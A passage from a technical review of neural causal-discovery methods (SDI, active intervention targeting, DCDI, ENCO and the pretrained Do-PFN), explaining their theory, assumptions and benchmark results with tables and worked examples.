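SDI identified the target 95% of the time in systems of three variables, 93% with four, 85% with five and 71% with eight. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time with three variables and 12.5% with eight. In tests with seven variables, learning with the targets SDI guessed went almost as well as learning with known ones. When the program chose targets at random or left no variable out, learning slowed sharply or failed, even with three variables.

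These interventions replaced whole mechanisms with random ones, which tends to change the data considerably. Subtler changes can be much harder to locate. Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri (2026) found this with *SCOUT*, a newer neural method for systems that may contain cycles. It learns a table of intervention targets alongside the graph, instead of guessing one target at a time. They tested it on ten variables, with one experiment on each, and scored the targets by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.1.

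| Change to the target | SCOUT's score, depending on the noise |
|---|---|
| Shifted noise | 1.00 |
| Rescaled noise | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Reversed effect of the causes | 0.26 to 0.61 |

Turkoglu and colleagues attribute the low scores to how little the last kind of intervention changes the data. With shifted noise, SCOUT still found every target in systems of 70 variables.

Other recent methods also infer the target differently. *MetaCaDI* (2025) compares its model's predictions with and without an intervention. Xu, Taeb and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*, avoid committing to an early guess about the targets. For each possible set of a variable's direct causes, their program finds the pattern of targets that gives the best score. It then selects one set per variable so that the graph has no cycles. A solver can certify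 that no other combination scores better, and it did so in 126 of 180 synthetic tests. Gradient-based methods such as SDI typically reach only a local optimum. However, the exact method requires linear relationships, Gaussian noise and hard interventions, and the best-scoring graph can still be wrong when data are limited.

### How well it recovers graphs

Ke and colleagues tested SDI on graphs with up to 13 variables, including chains, "colliders" in which every other variable causes the last one, tree-like "jungle" graphs, and fully connected graphs. They also used two published networks, Asia (8 variables, about lung disease) and Sachs (11 variables, about protein signalling). The table gives the structural Hamming distance from the true graph, using the worst of five runs for SDI. The last row gives the distance for a graph with no arrows.

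| Method | Asia | Sachs | Chain, 13 | Jungle, 13 | Collider, 13 | Full, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| ICP | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Nonlinear ICP | 8 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 28 |
| DAG-GNN | 10 | 19 | 14 | 16 | 12 | 77 |
| NOTEARS | 14 | 22 | 39 | 22 | 24 | 71 |
| No arrows | 8 | 17 | 12 | 22 | 12 | 78 |

SDI recovered most of the graphs exactly and got 7 edges wrong in a graph with 78. But the comparison exaggerates its lead, because NOTEARS and DAG-GNN received only observational data, which generally can't determine the direction of every arrow. Both did worse than a graph with no arrows on Asia, Sachs and the chain. ICP, nonlinear ICP and an exact Bayesian method by Eaton and Murphy did receive the interventional data. The Bayesian method also recovered Asia perfectly, but it ran out of memory on systems of more than ten variables.

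Ke and colleagues describe Asia and Sachs as real-world datasets, but they generated the data from published probability tables and flattened the distributions so that rare events would occur more often. The results show that SDI can handle graphs drawn by experts, but they don't show that it can handle real measurements.

In larger networks, SDI filled in missing arrows when given the rest of the graph. It recovered 37 of 40 in Alarm, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, and 45 of 50 in the 48-variable Barley network.

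SDI also needs a very large number of experiments. A typical run makes at least 500 passes through the phases, with 100 interventions in each pass, for a total of at least 50,000 interventions. Ke and colleagues usually limited each intervention to between 500 and 2,000 samples, but a run still needs at least 25 million samples. This is feasible in a simulator but rarely in a laboratory.

ENCO represents an arrow's direction separately from its existence. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2022) proves that ENCO converges to the right graph if the experimenter can intervene on every variable. In the paper's experiments, SDI made fewer errors than DCDI on five of six types of graph when data were scarce, but ENCO generally did better than both.

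### The test on unseen interventions

Ke and colleagues also tested whether a trained SDI model could predict the results of new interventions. They compared it, on four three-variable systems, with networks that always received all the other variables as inputs. Both models were given the intervention target, which was excluded from the scores. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the new data, where values closer to zero are better.

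| System | All inputs | SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Chain (X → Y → Z) | −0.4562 | −0.3801 |
| Fork (one cause, two effects) | −0.5036 | −0.4502 |
| Collider (two causes, one effect) | −0.5082 | −0.4677 |
| Confounder (one variable causes the other two, one of which also causes the other) | −0.3628 | −0.2819 |

SDI did better in every system, giving the observed outcomes a probability 4% to 8% higher on average. This makes sense because, as the previous section explained, the target of an intervention is a misleading input for predicting its own causes.

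Only the values given to the target were new in the test. Training had included interventions on every variable, so no targets were new. The test also didn't include interventions on several variables at once. Because the variables were categorical, the observational data probably included every category, so the networks didn't have to extrapolate the way a model of drug doses might.

The task was also easier than forecasting the result of an experiment, because the model predicted each variable from the observed values of its direct causes after the intervention. In a forecast, the model would have to generate those values itself, and errors in one variable could carry over to its effects.

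The networks with all inputs were also a weak comparison. They did not form a causal model, because every variable was an input to every other. A chain with its arrows reversed would have been more informative. It fits observational data equally well, so outperforming it would have shown that SDI benefits from learning the directions of the arrows.

### Choosing where to intervene

SDI learns from interventions on random targets, but many of these interventions add little information. For example, intervening on a variable with no effects reveals nothing about its causes, because SDI leaves the target out when scoring graphs. *Learning Neural Causal Models with Active Interventions* (Scherrer, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2021) proposed active intervention targeting (AIT), which chooses the intervention whose predicted results differ most across the current candidate graphs. AIT assumes that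 the experimenter can choose the targets and therefore normally knows them.

AIT first samples 100 graphs from SDI's current beliefs, ruling out cycles by choosing an ordering of the variables first. It then simulates an intervention on each possible target in every graph, using SDI's networks, and computes a score:

D = (variance between graphs) / (variance within graphs)

The numerator measures how far each graph's average prediction is from the average over all graphs. The denominator measures how much the simulated samples vary within each graph, so that noisy outcomes aren't mistaken for disagreement between graphs. For instance, do(X = 1) would help separate models A and B. AIT selects the target with the highest score.

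With 5 or 10 variables and clean data, SDI recovered every test graph with either random or active targets. Differences appeared with 15 variables:

| Graph | Errors with random targets | Errors with AIT |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 2 | 0 |
| Jungle | 7 | 0 |
| Fully connected (105 arrows) | 24 | 7 |
| Random, about 60 arrows (average of ten) | 7.2 | 0 |

AIT also needed fewer interventional samples than random targeting, especially on large or dense graphs. On Asia and Sachs, it reached the same number of errors with fewer samples. Scherrer and colleagues show the saving in learning curves but don't give an overall factor. Most of the saving comes later in training, because both strategies quickly find which variables have an arrow between them, but random targeting then takes much longer to determine the remaining directions. AIT concentrates on variables with many effects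 and rarely chooses those with none.

AIT made SDI more robust to wrong values in the data, up to a point. When 2% of all values were wrong, SDI averaged 6 errors per graph with randomly chosen intervention targets and none with AIT, on dense random graphs of ten variables. When 10% were wrong, both strategies did about as badly as a graph with no arrows.

Even with AIT, SDI uses far more interventions than theory requires. The settings allowed up to 25,000 interventions, counting repeats, while the N − 1 bound from the first section is 14 for 15 variables. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the number isn't optimal.

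Their main comparison was with random targeting, which can pick the same variable repeatedly while missing others. A simple alternative is round-robin targeting, which covers every variable once before repeating any. *Can Large Language Models Help Experimental Design for Causal Discovery?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included both in a test that used ENCO instead of SDI. Each strategy had 33 rounds of 32 interventional samples. The table gives the average number of errors over five runs.

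| Strategy | Alarm | Insurance | Child | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.8 | 26.0 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Round-robin | 25.0 | 17.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| AIT | 32.8 | 24.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| GIT | 19.6 | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| LeGIT | 17.4 | 12.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

AIT did worse than round-robin on all four networks, and with half as many samples it did no better than random targeting on any of them. Its score depends on the learned graph and mechanisms, which are unreliable when data are scarce.

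GIT, from *Trust Your ∇* (2022), chooses the target with the largest expected gradients, and thus the largest expected changes to the learned graph. It beat round-robin on all four networks here, but with half the samples it did worse on Child and Asia. LeGIT, from Li and colleagues, first prompts GPT-4o to suggest likely root causes from descriptions of the variables, and later switches to GIT. LeGIT had the best results in the table, but all four networks are well-known benchmarks, so GPT-4o's training data may have included their graphs.

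## DCDI: a guarantee for learning graphs from mixed data

Differentiable Causal Discovery with Interventions (DCDI), the method of Brouillard and colleagues, has the theoretical guarantee that SDI lacks. DCDI scores each graph, and under certain assumptions the highest-scoring graph is either the true one or one that the same experiments can't distinguish from it. The method is called "differentiable" because it follows gradients to change the graph gradually, instead of trying candidate graphs one at a time.

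SDI needs new interventions throughout training, while DCDI learns from a fixed collection of datasets. One dataset is observational, and each of the others comes from a single intervention, which can be hard or soft and can have several targets.

### How the datasets share mechanisms

Suppose there are d variables and K datasets, where dataset 1 is observational and Iₖ is the set of targets in dataset k. DCDI models the density of a record x in dataset k as

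f⁽ᵏ⁾(x) = ∏(j ∉ Iₖ) f(xⱼ; NN(Mⱼ ⊙ x; φⱼ⁽¹⁾)) × ∏(j ∈ Iₖ) f(xⱼ; NN(Mⱼ ⊙ x; φⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here Mⱼ is the part of the mask for variable Xⱼ, and ⊙ multiplies it with the record entry by entry, so the network NN receives only the direct causes of Xⱼ. The network outputs the parameters of a density f, such as the mean of a Gaussian. The first product covers the variables that the intervention does not target, whose networks use the same parameters, φⱼ⁽¹⁾, in every dataset. The second product covers the targets, whose networks get new parameters for each intervention.

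The score of a graph G is its best possible fit to all the datasets, minus a penalty λ for each arrow:

S(G) = max over φ of Σₖ E[log f⁽ᵏ⁾(x)] − λ|G|

A graph scores well only if a single mechanism for each variable fits every dataset where that variable wasn't a target. The true graph meets this condition, but a graph with a reversed arrow often doesn't. After a hard intervention, DCDI omits the target's term for that dataset from the score, as SDI does.

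### What an intervention on one end of a chain settles

Suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ form a chain in which neighbours agree with probability 0.9, as in the first section. Observational data can narrow the candidates only to three graphs: X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃, and X₁ ← X₂ → X₃. With perfectly fitted mechanisms, each has an average loss (negative log-likelihood) of 1.34 on this data.

Now an experimenter sets X₁ to 1 with probability 0.9, regardless of its causes. The table shows the sum of the average losses on the two datasets, leaving out the term for X₁, the intervention target, in the second.

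| Graph | Loss if X₁ causes X₂ | Loss if X₂ causes X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | 1.99 | 2.53 |
| X₁ ← X₂ → X₃ | 2.26 | 2.36 |
| X₁ ← X₂ ← X₃ | 2.26 | 2.36 |

If X₁ causes X₂, the intervention raises the share of records with X₂ = 1 from 50% to 82%. The first graph fits both datasets with the same mechanism for X₂. In the second graph nothing causes X₂, so a single percentage has to fit both datasets, and the best fit is 66%. The third graph fits equally badly. The intervention therefore identifies the whole graph, including the direction of the arrow between X₂ and X₃, even though the experimenter intervened on neither variable.

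If X₂ causes X₁, the intervention changes neither X₂ nor X₃, which rules out the first graph. The other two have the same loss, and more data from the same experiment would not separate them. They form an interventional Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that can produce the same distributions in all the datasets. They still predict different results for new experiments. For example, setting X₃ to 1 would make X₂ = 1 with probability 0.9 if X₃ causes X₂, and 0.5 otherwise. DCDI returns a single graph, so users have to work out from the list of targets which of its arrows the data determine.

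A graphical rule gives the same result without any calculation. For each intervention, the rule adds a node to the graph with an arrow to each target. Two graphs are interventionally equivalent if these enlarged graphs connect the same pairs and have the same colliders, meaning places where arrows from two unconnected nodes meet. When X₂ causes X₁, the arrows from X₂ and the added node meet at X₁, whereas no arrows meet there when X₁ causes X₂. A further intervention on X₂ or X₃ would separate the two remaining graphs in the same way. The rule also implies that intervening on every variable separately always leaves only the true graph.

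### The theorem and its assumptions

Brouillard and colleagues prove that, if λ is positive but small enough, every graph with the maximum score is interventionally equivalent to the true one. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a known observational dataset, and the following:

- The true graph has no cycles, and no hidden common cause affects the variables.
- The networks have enough capacity to represent the true distributions exactly.
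- The data are faithful to the graph. Every independence in the observational data has to follow from the graph, so two effects can't cancel each other out exactly. Every intervention also has to change all the distributions that the graph allows it to change.
- The model gives every possible record a positive density, as a Gaussian does.
- The true distributions have finite entropy, which keeps the true graph's score finite, so that other scores can be compared with it.

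The proof relies on the fact that the true graph's score exceeds another graph's by that graph's misfit plus λ times the number of extra arrows it has. A graph outside the equivalence class either fits imperfectly or has more arrows than necessary. A sparser graph could score higher only if its smaller penalty outweighed its worse fit, and a small enough λ prevents this. In the chain example, when X₁ causes X₂, any λ below 0.63 is small enough.

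Faithfulness can fail in ways that are hard to notice. In an example from Brouillard and colleagues, X₁ is a fair coin and X₂ copies it with probability 0.75. An intervention on X₂ makes it take the opposite value from X₁ with probability 0.75. X₂ still has a 50% chance of being 1, although its mechanism has changed completely. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) aims to weaken the faithfulness assumption by learning from interventions alone.

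### Searching for the best graph

The theorem is about the exact maximum of the score, but a computer can't find it by checking every graph when there are many variables. DCDI therefore makes the mask random, as SDI does, and trains the arrow probabilities together with the networks. The penalty becomes λ times the sum of these probabilities.

The program computes the likelihood with sampled zeros and ones but calculates the gradient from a smooth approximation. This makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy than the kind of estimate SDI uses. Brouillard and colleagues also tried letting the mask entries take any value between 0 and 1, but the results were much worse. They suspect that as an entry shrank, the network's weight on that input grew to offset it, so the arrow was never effectively removed.

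To rule out cycles, DCDI uses the same condition as the masked neural causal model:

h = tr(eᴬ) − d = tr(A) + tr(A²)/2! + tr(A³)/3! + … = 0

where A is the matrix of arrow probabilities and the k-th term covers loops of k steps. If X → Y and Y → X both have probability 0.5, h is 0.26, and it falls to 0 when either arrow disappears. A loop of three certain arrows gives h = 0.50. SDI's penalty would miss this loop. The constraint comes from NOTEARS, the method for linear systems that SDI outperformed in the previous section.

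DCDI imposes the constraint gradually, with a procedure called the augmented Lagrangian. It maximises

score − γh − (μ/2)h²

with γ = 0 and μ = 10⁻⁸ at first, so cycles cost almost nothing. Each time progress on held-out data stops, the program adds μh to γ. It also doubles μ if h has not fallen by at least 10% since the last round. Training ends when h is at most 10⁻⁸ and the arrows with probabilities above 0.5 form an acyclic graph.

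Brouillard and colleagues describe one run on a sparse linear system of ten variables. After 20,000 steps, DCDI had removed many false arrows but had not yet determined the directions of those that remained. It finished after about 62,000 steps with one arrow reversed. The data included a separate intervention on every variable, so the theorem rules out every graph except the true one. The error must have come from the limited data or from the search, which may stop at a graph that is better than similar graphs but not the best overall.

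### Unknown targets and flexible densities

When the intervention targets are unknown, DCDI learns them with a second random mask, which has one entry for each variable in each dataset. An entry of 1 means that the variable was a target in that dataset and gets its own mechanism there. A second penalty, λ_R for each target, stops DCDI from accounting for every difference between datasets by adding targets. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, maximizing the score identifies both the true targets and the correct equivalence class, so in principle DCDI can learn as much about the graph without knowing the targets.

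DCDI also has two versions that differ in the density f: DCDI-G uses a Gaussian, and DCDI-DSF uses a normalizing flow that can represent practically any density. This difference matters for the capacity assumption. In one test, Y was either wX plus noise or −wX plus noise, depending on a hidden switch that affected only Y. The data formed a cross, in which the average of Y was the same for every X. DCDI-G wrongly returned no edge between the variables, while DCDI-DSF returned an edge in the correct direction. With observational data alone, so much flexibility usually makes the direction harder to identify, but enough interventions remove this problem.

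### Results on simulated systems

The main tests used systems of 10 and 20 variables, with 10,000 records split between observational data and as many interventions as variables. The table shows averages over ten 20-variable systems, using hard interventions with known targets. Each cell lists the SHD, then the structural intervention distance (SID), which is the number of ordered pairs of variables, out of 380, with a wrong interventional distribution. GIES assumes linear relationships, and CAM assumes that the effects of different causes add up.

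| System | GIES | CAM | DCDI-G | DCDI-DSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, about 20 arrows | 3.2 / 1.1 | 5.4 / 8.2 | 5.4 / 13.4 | 3.6 / 6.0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise, about 20 arrows | 40.3 / 7.5 | 7.5 / 5.6 | 21.8 / 11.6 | 4.3 / 19.7 |
| Nonlinear, other noise, about 20 arrows | 26.9 / 9.5 | 6.1 / 18.1 | 13.9 / 13.7 | 8.3 / 32.4 |
| Linear, about 80 arrows | 53.1 / 82.9 | 91.1 / 167.8 | 23.7 / 112.8 | 16.6 / 92.5 |
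| Nonlinear, additive noise, about 80 arrows | 103.2 / 120.1 | 105.7 / 108.7 | 35.2 / 109.8 | 26.7 / 105.3 |
| Nonlinear, other noise, about 80 arrows | 80.1 / 96.7 | 101.8 / 142.5 | 16.8 / 82.5 | 11.8 / 102.3 |

On the dense graphs, both versions of DCDI got fewer than half as many arrows wrong as GIES or CAM. Most of this advantage disappears under the SID, which counts wrong interventional distributions. GIES had a lower SID than either version of DCDI on all the sparse systems and on the dense linear one. But GIES often returned far too many arrows, and extra arrows don't raise the SID. Even the lowest SID on a dense system, 82.5, means that over a fifth of the pairs of variables would get a wrong interventional distribution.

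With ten variables, each variable had its own intervention, so the theorem predicts no errors, but DCDI-DSF averaged between 0.9 and 7.0, depending on the type of system. Hiding the targets also added errors that the second theorem doesn't predict. On the dense systems of 20 variables, DCDI-DSF's errors rose from 16.6 to 32.5, from 26.7 to 42.4, and from 11.8 to 27.7. It still did better than UT-IGSP, an earlier method for unknown targets, which made at least 67 errors on each even with its settings chosen to suit the true graphs.

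DCDI benefited from the interventions. On the dense linear systems, DCDI-G made 23.7 errors with mixed data and 64.4 with the same number of purely observational records. When it received the mixed data but treated them all as observational, it made 56.7. The benefit depended on how much the interventions changed the mechanisms. When soft interventions altered them only slightly, using the information about interventions made no noticeable difference.

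### Clues that simulators leave in the data

Simulated data can also reveal the graph by accident. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variance grows from causes to effects in typical simulations, because each variable combines variation from its causes with its own noise.

Suppose A has variance 1, and B equals A plus noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. For each direction, a method that minimises squared error adds the variance of the supposed cause to the variance left in the supposed effect once the cause is known, then picks the direction with the smaller total. The total is 1 + 1 = 2 for A → B and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for B → A, so the method picks the right direction. Recording A in units ten times smaller raises its variance to 100. The totals become 100 + 1 = 101 and 2 + 50 = 52, so the method now picks the wrong direction.

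Reisach and colleagues measured this clue with "varsortability", the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Chance would give 0.5. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice, and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. They also built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, another gradient-based method. When they rescaled all variables to the same variance, the simple method did no better than guessing and NOTEARS became far less accurate.

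Rescaling the finished data doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. In a chain of four variables where each equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours increase along the chain, from 0.71 to 0.82 to 0.87, and rescaling doesn't change them. One remedy is to rescale each variable during simulation, before computing its effects, which would make all three correlations 0.71. Reisach and colleagues recommend that researchers report varsortability, say whether they rescaled the data, and include the simple sorting method as a baseline.

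The criticism applies only partly to DCDI. Brouillard and colleagues had already rescaled their simulated data, so differences in variance can't explain the results, though patterns in the correlations might have helped. Such patterns would also have been present in the purely observational data, on which DCDI-G made almost three times as many errors, so they can't explain why it did better with interventions.

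### Real proteins and unseen interventions

The only real data in the DCDI paper are the Sachs measurements of 11 signalling proteins in human cells. Varsortability in these data is just 0.57. Brouillard and colleagues used 1,755 observational records and 4,091 from interventions on five of the proteins, and compared the learned graphs with an expert graph of 17 arrows.

| Method | SHD | SID | Correct | Reversed | Missing | False |
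|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGSP | 18 | 54 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GIES | 38 | 34 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 41 |
| CAM | 35 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| DCDI-G | 36 | 43 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 25 |
| DCDI-DSF | 33 | 47 | 6 | 9 | 2 | 22 |

A graph with no arrows would have an SHD of 17, better than every method in the table. Both versions of DCDI found 15 of the 17 connections but reversed nine of them, so they did no better than guessing the directions. The test may explain some of the poor results, because experts dispute the reference graph, the reagents may have affected more than their intended targets, and cell signalling often contains feedback loops, which DCDI assumes are absent.

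In an appendix, Brouillard and colleagues test prediction more directly. They removed the data from one intervention, learned a graph from the rest, and measured the likelihood of the removed data. To compare the methods fairly, they fitted the same kind of normalizing flow to each method's graph. The removed intervention had a new target, so this test is harder than the one for SDI, where only the values were new. On ten dense nonlinear systems of ten variables, the two versions of DCDI did best.

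On the protein data, the held-out intervention acted on Akt. IGSP predicted the results best, followed by DCDI-G, although IGSP had the worst SID in the table and CAM the best. One held-out intervention is too little evidence to rank the methods, but it shows that a better score against the expert graph doesn't guarantee better predictions. As in SDI's test, the score excluded the target and used the measured values of each variable's causes, so the models never had to predict a whole experiment.

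### Later methods

Computing the matrix exponential takes time proportional to d³ at every training step, where d is the number of variables. With 100 variables, DCDI became much slower and was only about as accurate as GIES, which ran far faster. Brouillard and colleagues attribute DCDI's limited accuracy to overfitting, since each network then has up to 99 inputs.

ENCO avoids the acyclicity constraint. It fits its networks to observational data and uses interventional data to compare graphs. The probability of an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ is σ(γᵢⱼ)σ(θᵢⱼ), where γᵢⱼ controls whether the arrow exists and θᵢⱼ controls its direction. Because θⱼᵢ = −θᵢⱼ, the two directions can't both be likely. ENCO raises γᵢⱼ when adding the arrow improves the prediction of Xⱼ by more than the penalty for an extra arrow. It updates θᵢⱼ only after interventions on Xᵢ or Xⱼ, because only those reliably reveal the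 direction.

*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* reports that its method, ENCO, averages less than one error on simulated graphs of 1,000 variables and runs in less than nine hours. ENCO doesn't strictly need faithfulness, but its guarantee requires a hard intervention on every variable. DCDI's theorem covers any set of interventions and describes which graphs remain possible when some variables were never intervened on.

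Recent methods keep much of DCDI's framework. *PACER* describes DCDI's constrained likelihood as background, along with a later variant that can replace the matrix exponential with the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue), which is also zero only when the graph has no cycles. *PACER* accepts discrete, continuous or mixed data and, like DCDI, returns one member of the interventional equivalence class. Bayesian methods instead estimate how probable different graphs are. *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs* (2026) shows that its Bayesian approach reduces to maximising a score if all graphs are equally likely beforehand.

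Other methods address DCDI's two practical weaknesses, its imperfect search and its single answer. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the exact solver of Xu and colleagues avoids the imperfect search. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents TICL, which leaves a connection undirected when the data can't determine its direction. TICL adds a column to the data for each intervention, much like the extra nodes in the graphical rule above. It then samples plausible graphs, generates artificial data from each, and trains a classifier on these examples to recognise connections and their directions in the real data. On published networks of discrete variables, TICL outperformed earlier methods at finding both the graph and the unknown targets.

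Most of these methods still assume that there are no hidden common causes. *PACER*, TICL and *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* (2025) all do, while ENCO has an extension that can detect some of them. The assumption fails in Model C from the first section, where only a hidden coin links X and Y. Suppose DCDI receives observational data from this model and two experiments, one that randomises X and one that randomises Y. Neither experiment shows any effect. But a graph without an arrow between X and Y can't fit their agreement in the observational data, so for any λ below 0.09 a graph with an arrow scores highest. If that arrow runs from X to Y, the fitted model predicts that setting X to 1 makes Y = 1 with probability 0.65, although the experiment on X, which was part of the training data, gave 0.5.

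## Do-PFN: pretraining on simulated interventions

SDI and DCDI train new networks for each system they study. Another approach is to train one network on millions of simulated systems, so that it can answer questions about a new dataset without further training. *Do-PFN* (Robertson, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does this with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, but one that reads tables of numbers instead of text. It takes a table of observational records and predicts what would happen to an individual under an intervention. The user supplies no causal graph or experimental data. Because observational data are usually consistent with several answers, the predictions also depend on the simulated systems used in training.

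### How the training works

PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network", where the prior is the probability distribution from which a simulator draws its systems. An earlier PFN, TabPFN, takes a table of complete records and fills in a missing column for new records. Do-PFN has a similar architecture, plus a marker for the treatment column, whose values are 0 or 1. The other columns are the outcome and any covariates, such as a patient's age.

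Each training step has five parts:

1. The simulator draws a random SCM with up to ten variables. It computes each variable by taking a weighted sum of the direct causes, applying one of three functions (the square, the hyperbolic tangent, or one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and adding noise.
2. It generates a table D of observational records from this SCM, with a random length between 10 and 2,200.
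3. It simulates interventions on further individuals from the same SCM, enough to bring the total to 2,200. For each one, it draws the noise, records the covariates as they were before treatment, sets the treatment to 0 or 1, and computes the outcome with the same noise.
4. The transformer reads D and each individual's covariates x and treatment t, and outputs a probability distribution q for the outcome.
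5. The program compares these distributions with the simulated outcomes and adjusts the transformer to reduce the loss:

L = −Σₖ log q(yₖ | do(tₖ), xₖ, D)

When a treatment changes the covariates, it matters that they are recorded beforehand. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug for high blood pressure knows the patient's current pressure, not what it will be after treatment.

Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters, far fewer than most language models. Training took 48 hours on a single RTX 2080 graphics card. The parameters then stay fixed, and the network processes a new dataset in one pass.

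### What the loss rewards

Robertson and colleagues prove that this training minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true interventional distribution and the network's prediction. For a given SCM, the expected loss equals that divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution. The entropy doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the loss also minimises the divergence.

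The average runs over everything the simulator can produce. The network sees the table but not the SCM behind it, so it has to give the same answer for every SCM that could have produced that table. The best it can do is to average their answers, weighted by how probable each SCM is given the data:

q(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ p(SCM | x, D) × p(y | do(t), x, SCM)

For a continuous range of SCMs, the sum becomes an integral. Robertson and colleagues stress that the result doesn't mean the network can estimate every causal effect.

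Models A, B and C from the first section show why. In model A, X causes Y; in B, Y causes X; and in C, a hidden coin drives both. Suppose a simulator contains only these three and draws each one a third of the time. All three produce the same observational frequencies, so no table, however long, makes one more probable than another. A perfectly trained network therefore predicts

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.6

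This is wrong for all three models. The predicted effect of X is 0.2, while the true effect is 0.6 in A and zero in B and C. The average divergence is 0.044, and neither more data nor a larger network can reduce it. The answer also changes with the simulator. If it drew model A 80% of the time, the same table would give 0.74.

A user who receives the answer 0.6 can't tell whether the probability is 0.6 or whether the answer is a weighted average of two plausible values, 0.8 and 0.5. The methods in the section on hidden common causes would report a range instead.

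### Six case studies

Robertson and colleagues tested Do-PFN on 100 datasets from each of six kinds of simulated system. In the first three, the covariates include a common cause of treatment and outcome, a mediator (a variable through which the treatment acts), or both. The fourth has a hidden common cause that makes the effect unidentifiable. The last two are meant to require the back-door and front-door adjustments.

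The most informative baseline is "Dont-PFN", a similar transformer trained on the same simulator to predict observational outcomes. Do-PFN predicted outcomes under intervention significantly more accurately, so its advantage came from training on simulated interventions, not just on simulated tables. Do-PFN also beat TabPFN and a random forest. In a seventh system, where the covariates were independent of the treatment, ordinary regression did about as well as Do-PFN, as expected.

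Other baselines received the true graph and used the DoWhy library with a TabPFN model for each mechanism. Do-PFN predicted outcomes better on average than the ordinary version of this baseline, but worse than a version that also infers each individual's noise. It estimated effects about as well as the version that infers noise, and significantly better than standard methods that don't use a graph. Its predictions were weakest for the system with a mediator, where it overestimated outcomes under both treatments, but those errors largely cancelled out in the estimated effect.

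Do-PFN seemed to handle larger graphs without trouble. It remained competitive on 500 datasets from graphs with 4 to 10 variables and up to 43 arrows, even though ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ different acyclic graphs.

The case studies draw their functions and weights the same way the training simulator does, so they mostly test whether the training worked. They are also hard to reconstruct, because the paper prints identical equations for the back-door and front-door systems, and in neither does the treatment affect the outcome. This is probably a misprint. Do-PFN also did well in two tests on real data, one on smartphone sales and one on law school admissions. But the "true" outcomes in those tests came from DoWhy models fitted to an agreed graph, so the tests measured agreement with another model rather than with an experiment.

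### Calibration when the effect isn't identifiable

A model is well calibrated if its 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Do-PFN's intervals were slightly too wide in the case studies with identifiable effects. With the hidden common cause, where no method can determine the exact effect, its predictions were much more spread out and its intervals had the right coverage. It also had the lowest error of any method in that setting.

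This is an advantage over a method that returns a confident wrong number, but the calibration applies to the simulator's systems as a group. In the example with three models, the prediction of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated because Y is 1 in exactly 60% of cases under do(X=1) across all the simulated datasets, but the right figure for any single dataset is 80% or 50%. Someone studying one real system needs the figure for that system, and the simulator may not produce systems like it as often as they occur in the world. Robertson and colleagues leave open how Do-PFN's uncertainty relates to the formal limits on identifiability.

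### How additive noise can give away the graph

Ejaz and colleagues argue that Do-PFN's simulator makes the problem easier than it looks. If every mechanism is a nonlinear function plus independent noise and there are no hidden common causes, observational data identify the causal graph and therefore the effect of an intervention.

For example, suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X² plus a little noise. Then X can't be written as a function of Y plus independent noise. X is always 0 when Y is near 0, but it is either −1 or 1 when Y is near 1, so the noise in X would have to be much larger in the second case. A simulator that only adds noise therefore never produces these data with Y as the cause, and a network trained on it learns that X must be the cause.

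Other systems can produce the same data. For example, Y may be generated first, and whenever it is near 1, X is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Setting X to 1 would then have no effect on Y, which would still be near 1 only two-thirds of the time. The network would predict that Y is always near 1, and more data would make it more confident.

Do-PFN's simulator isn't quite this restrictive, since Robertson and colleagues say it includes systems with unidentifiable effects. But the argument may partly explain how Do-PFN succeeds without being given a causal graph. It also shows that the simulator contains causal assumptions even if the user never states any.

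### Narrower priors

Other pretrained models encode their assumptions as restrictions on the simulator. CausalPFN, also from 2025, assumes that the covariates include every common cause of treatment and outcome. According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (Danisman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), CausalPFN's simulator takes random columns from real and synthetic tables as the expected outcomes with and without treatment, then assigns treatment with a probability that depends only on the covariates. MACE-TNP, introduced in the first section, allows any acyclic graph but no hidden common causes.

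Applied to the three-model example, with equal weights for the models that remain, these assumptions give quite different answers:

| Models in the simulator | Assumption | P(Y=1 under do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | None that excludes a model | 0.6 |
| A and B | No hidden common causes, as in MACE-TNP | 0.65 |
| A | X is the treatment and nothing hidden affects both, as in CausalPFN | 0.8 |

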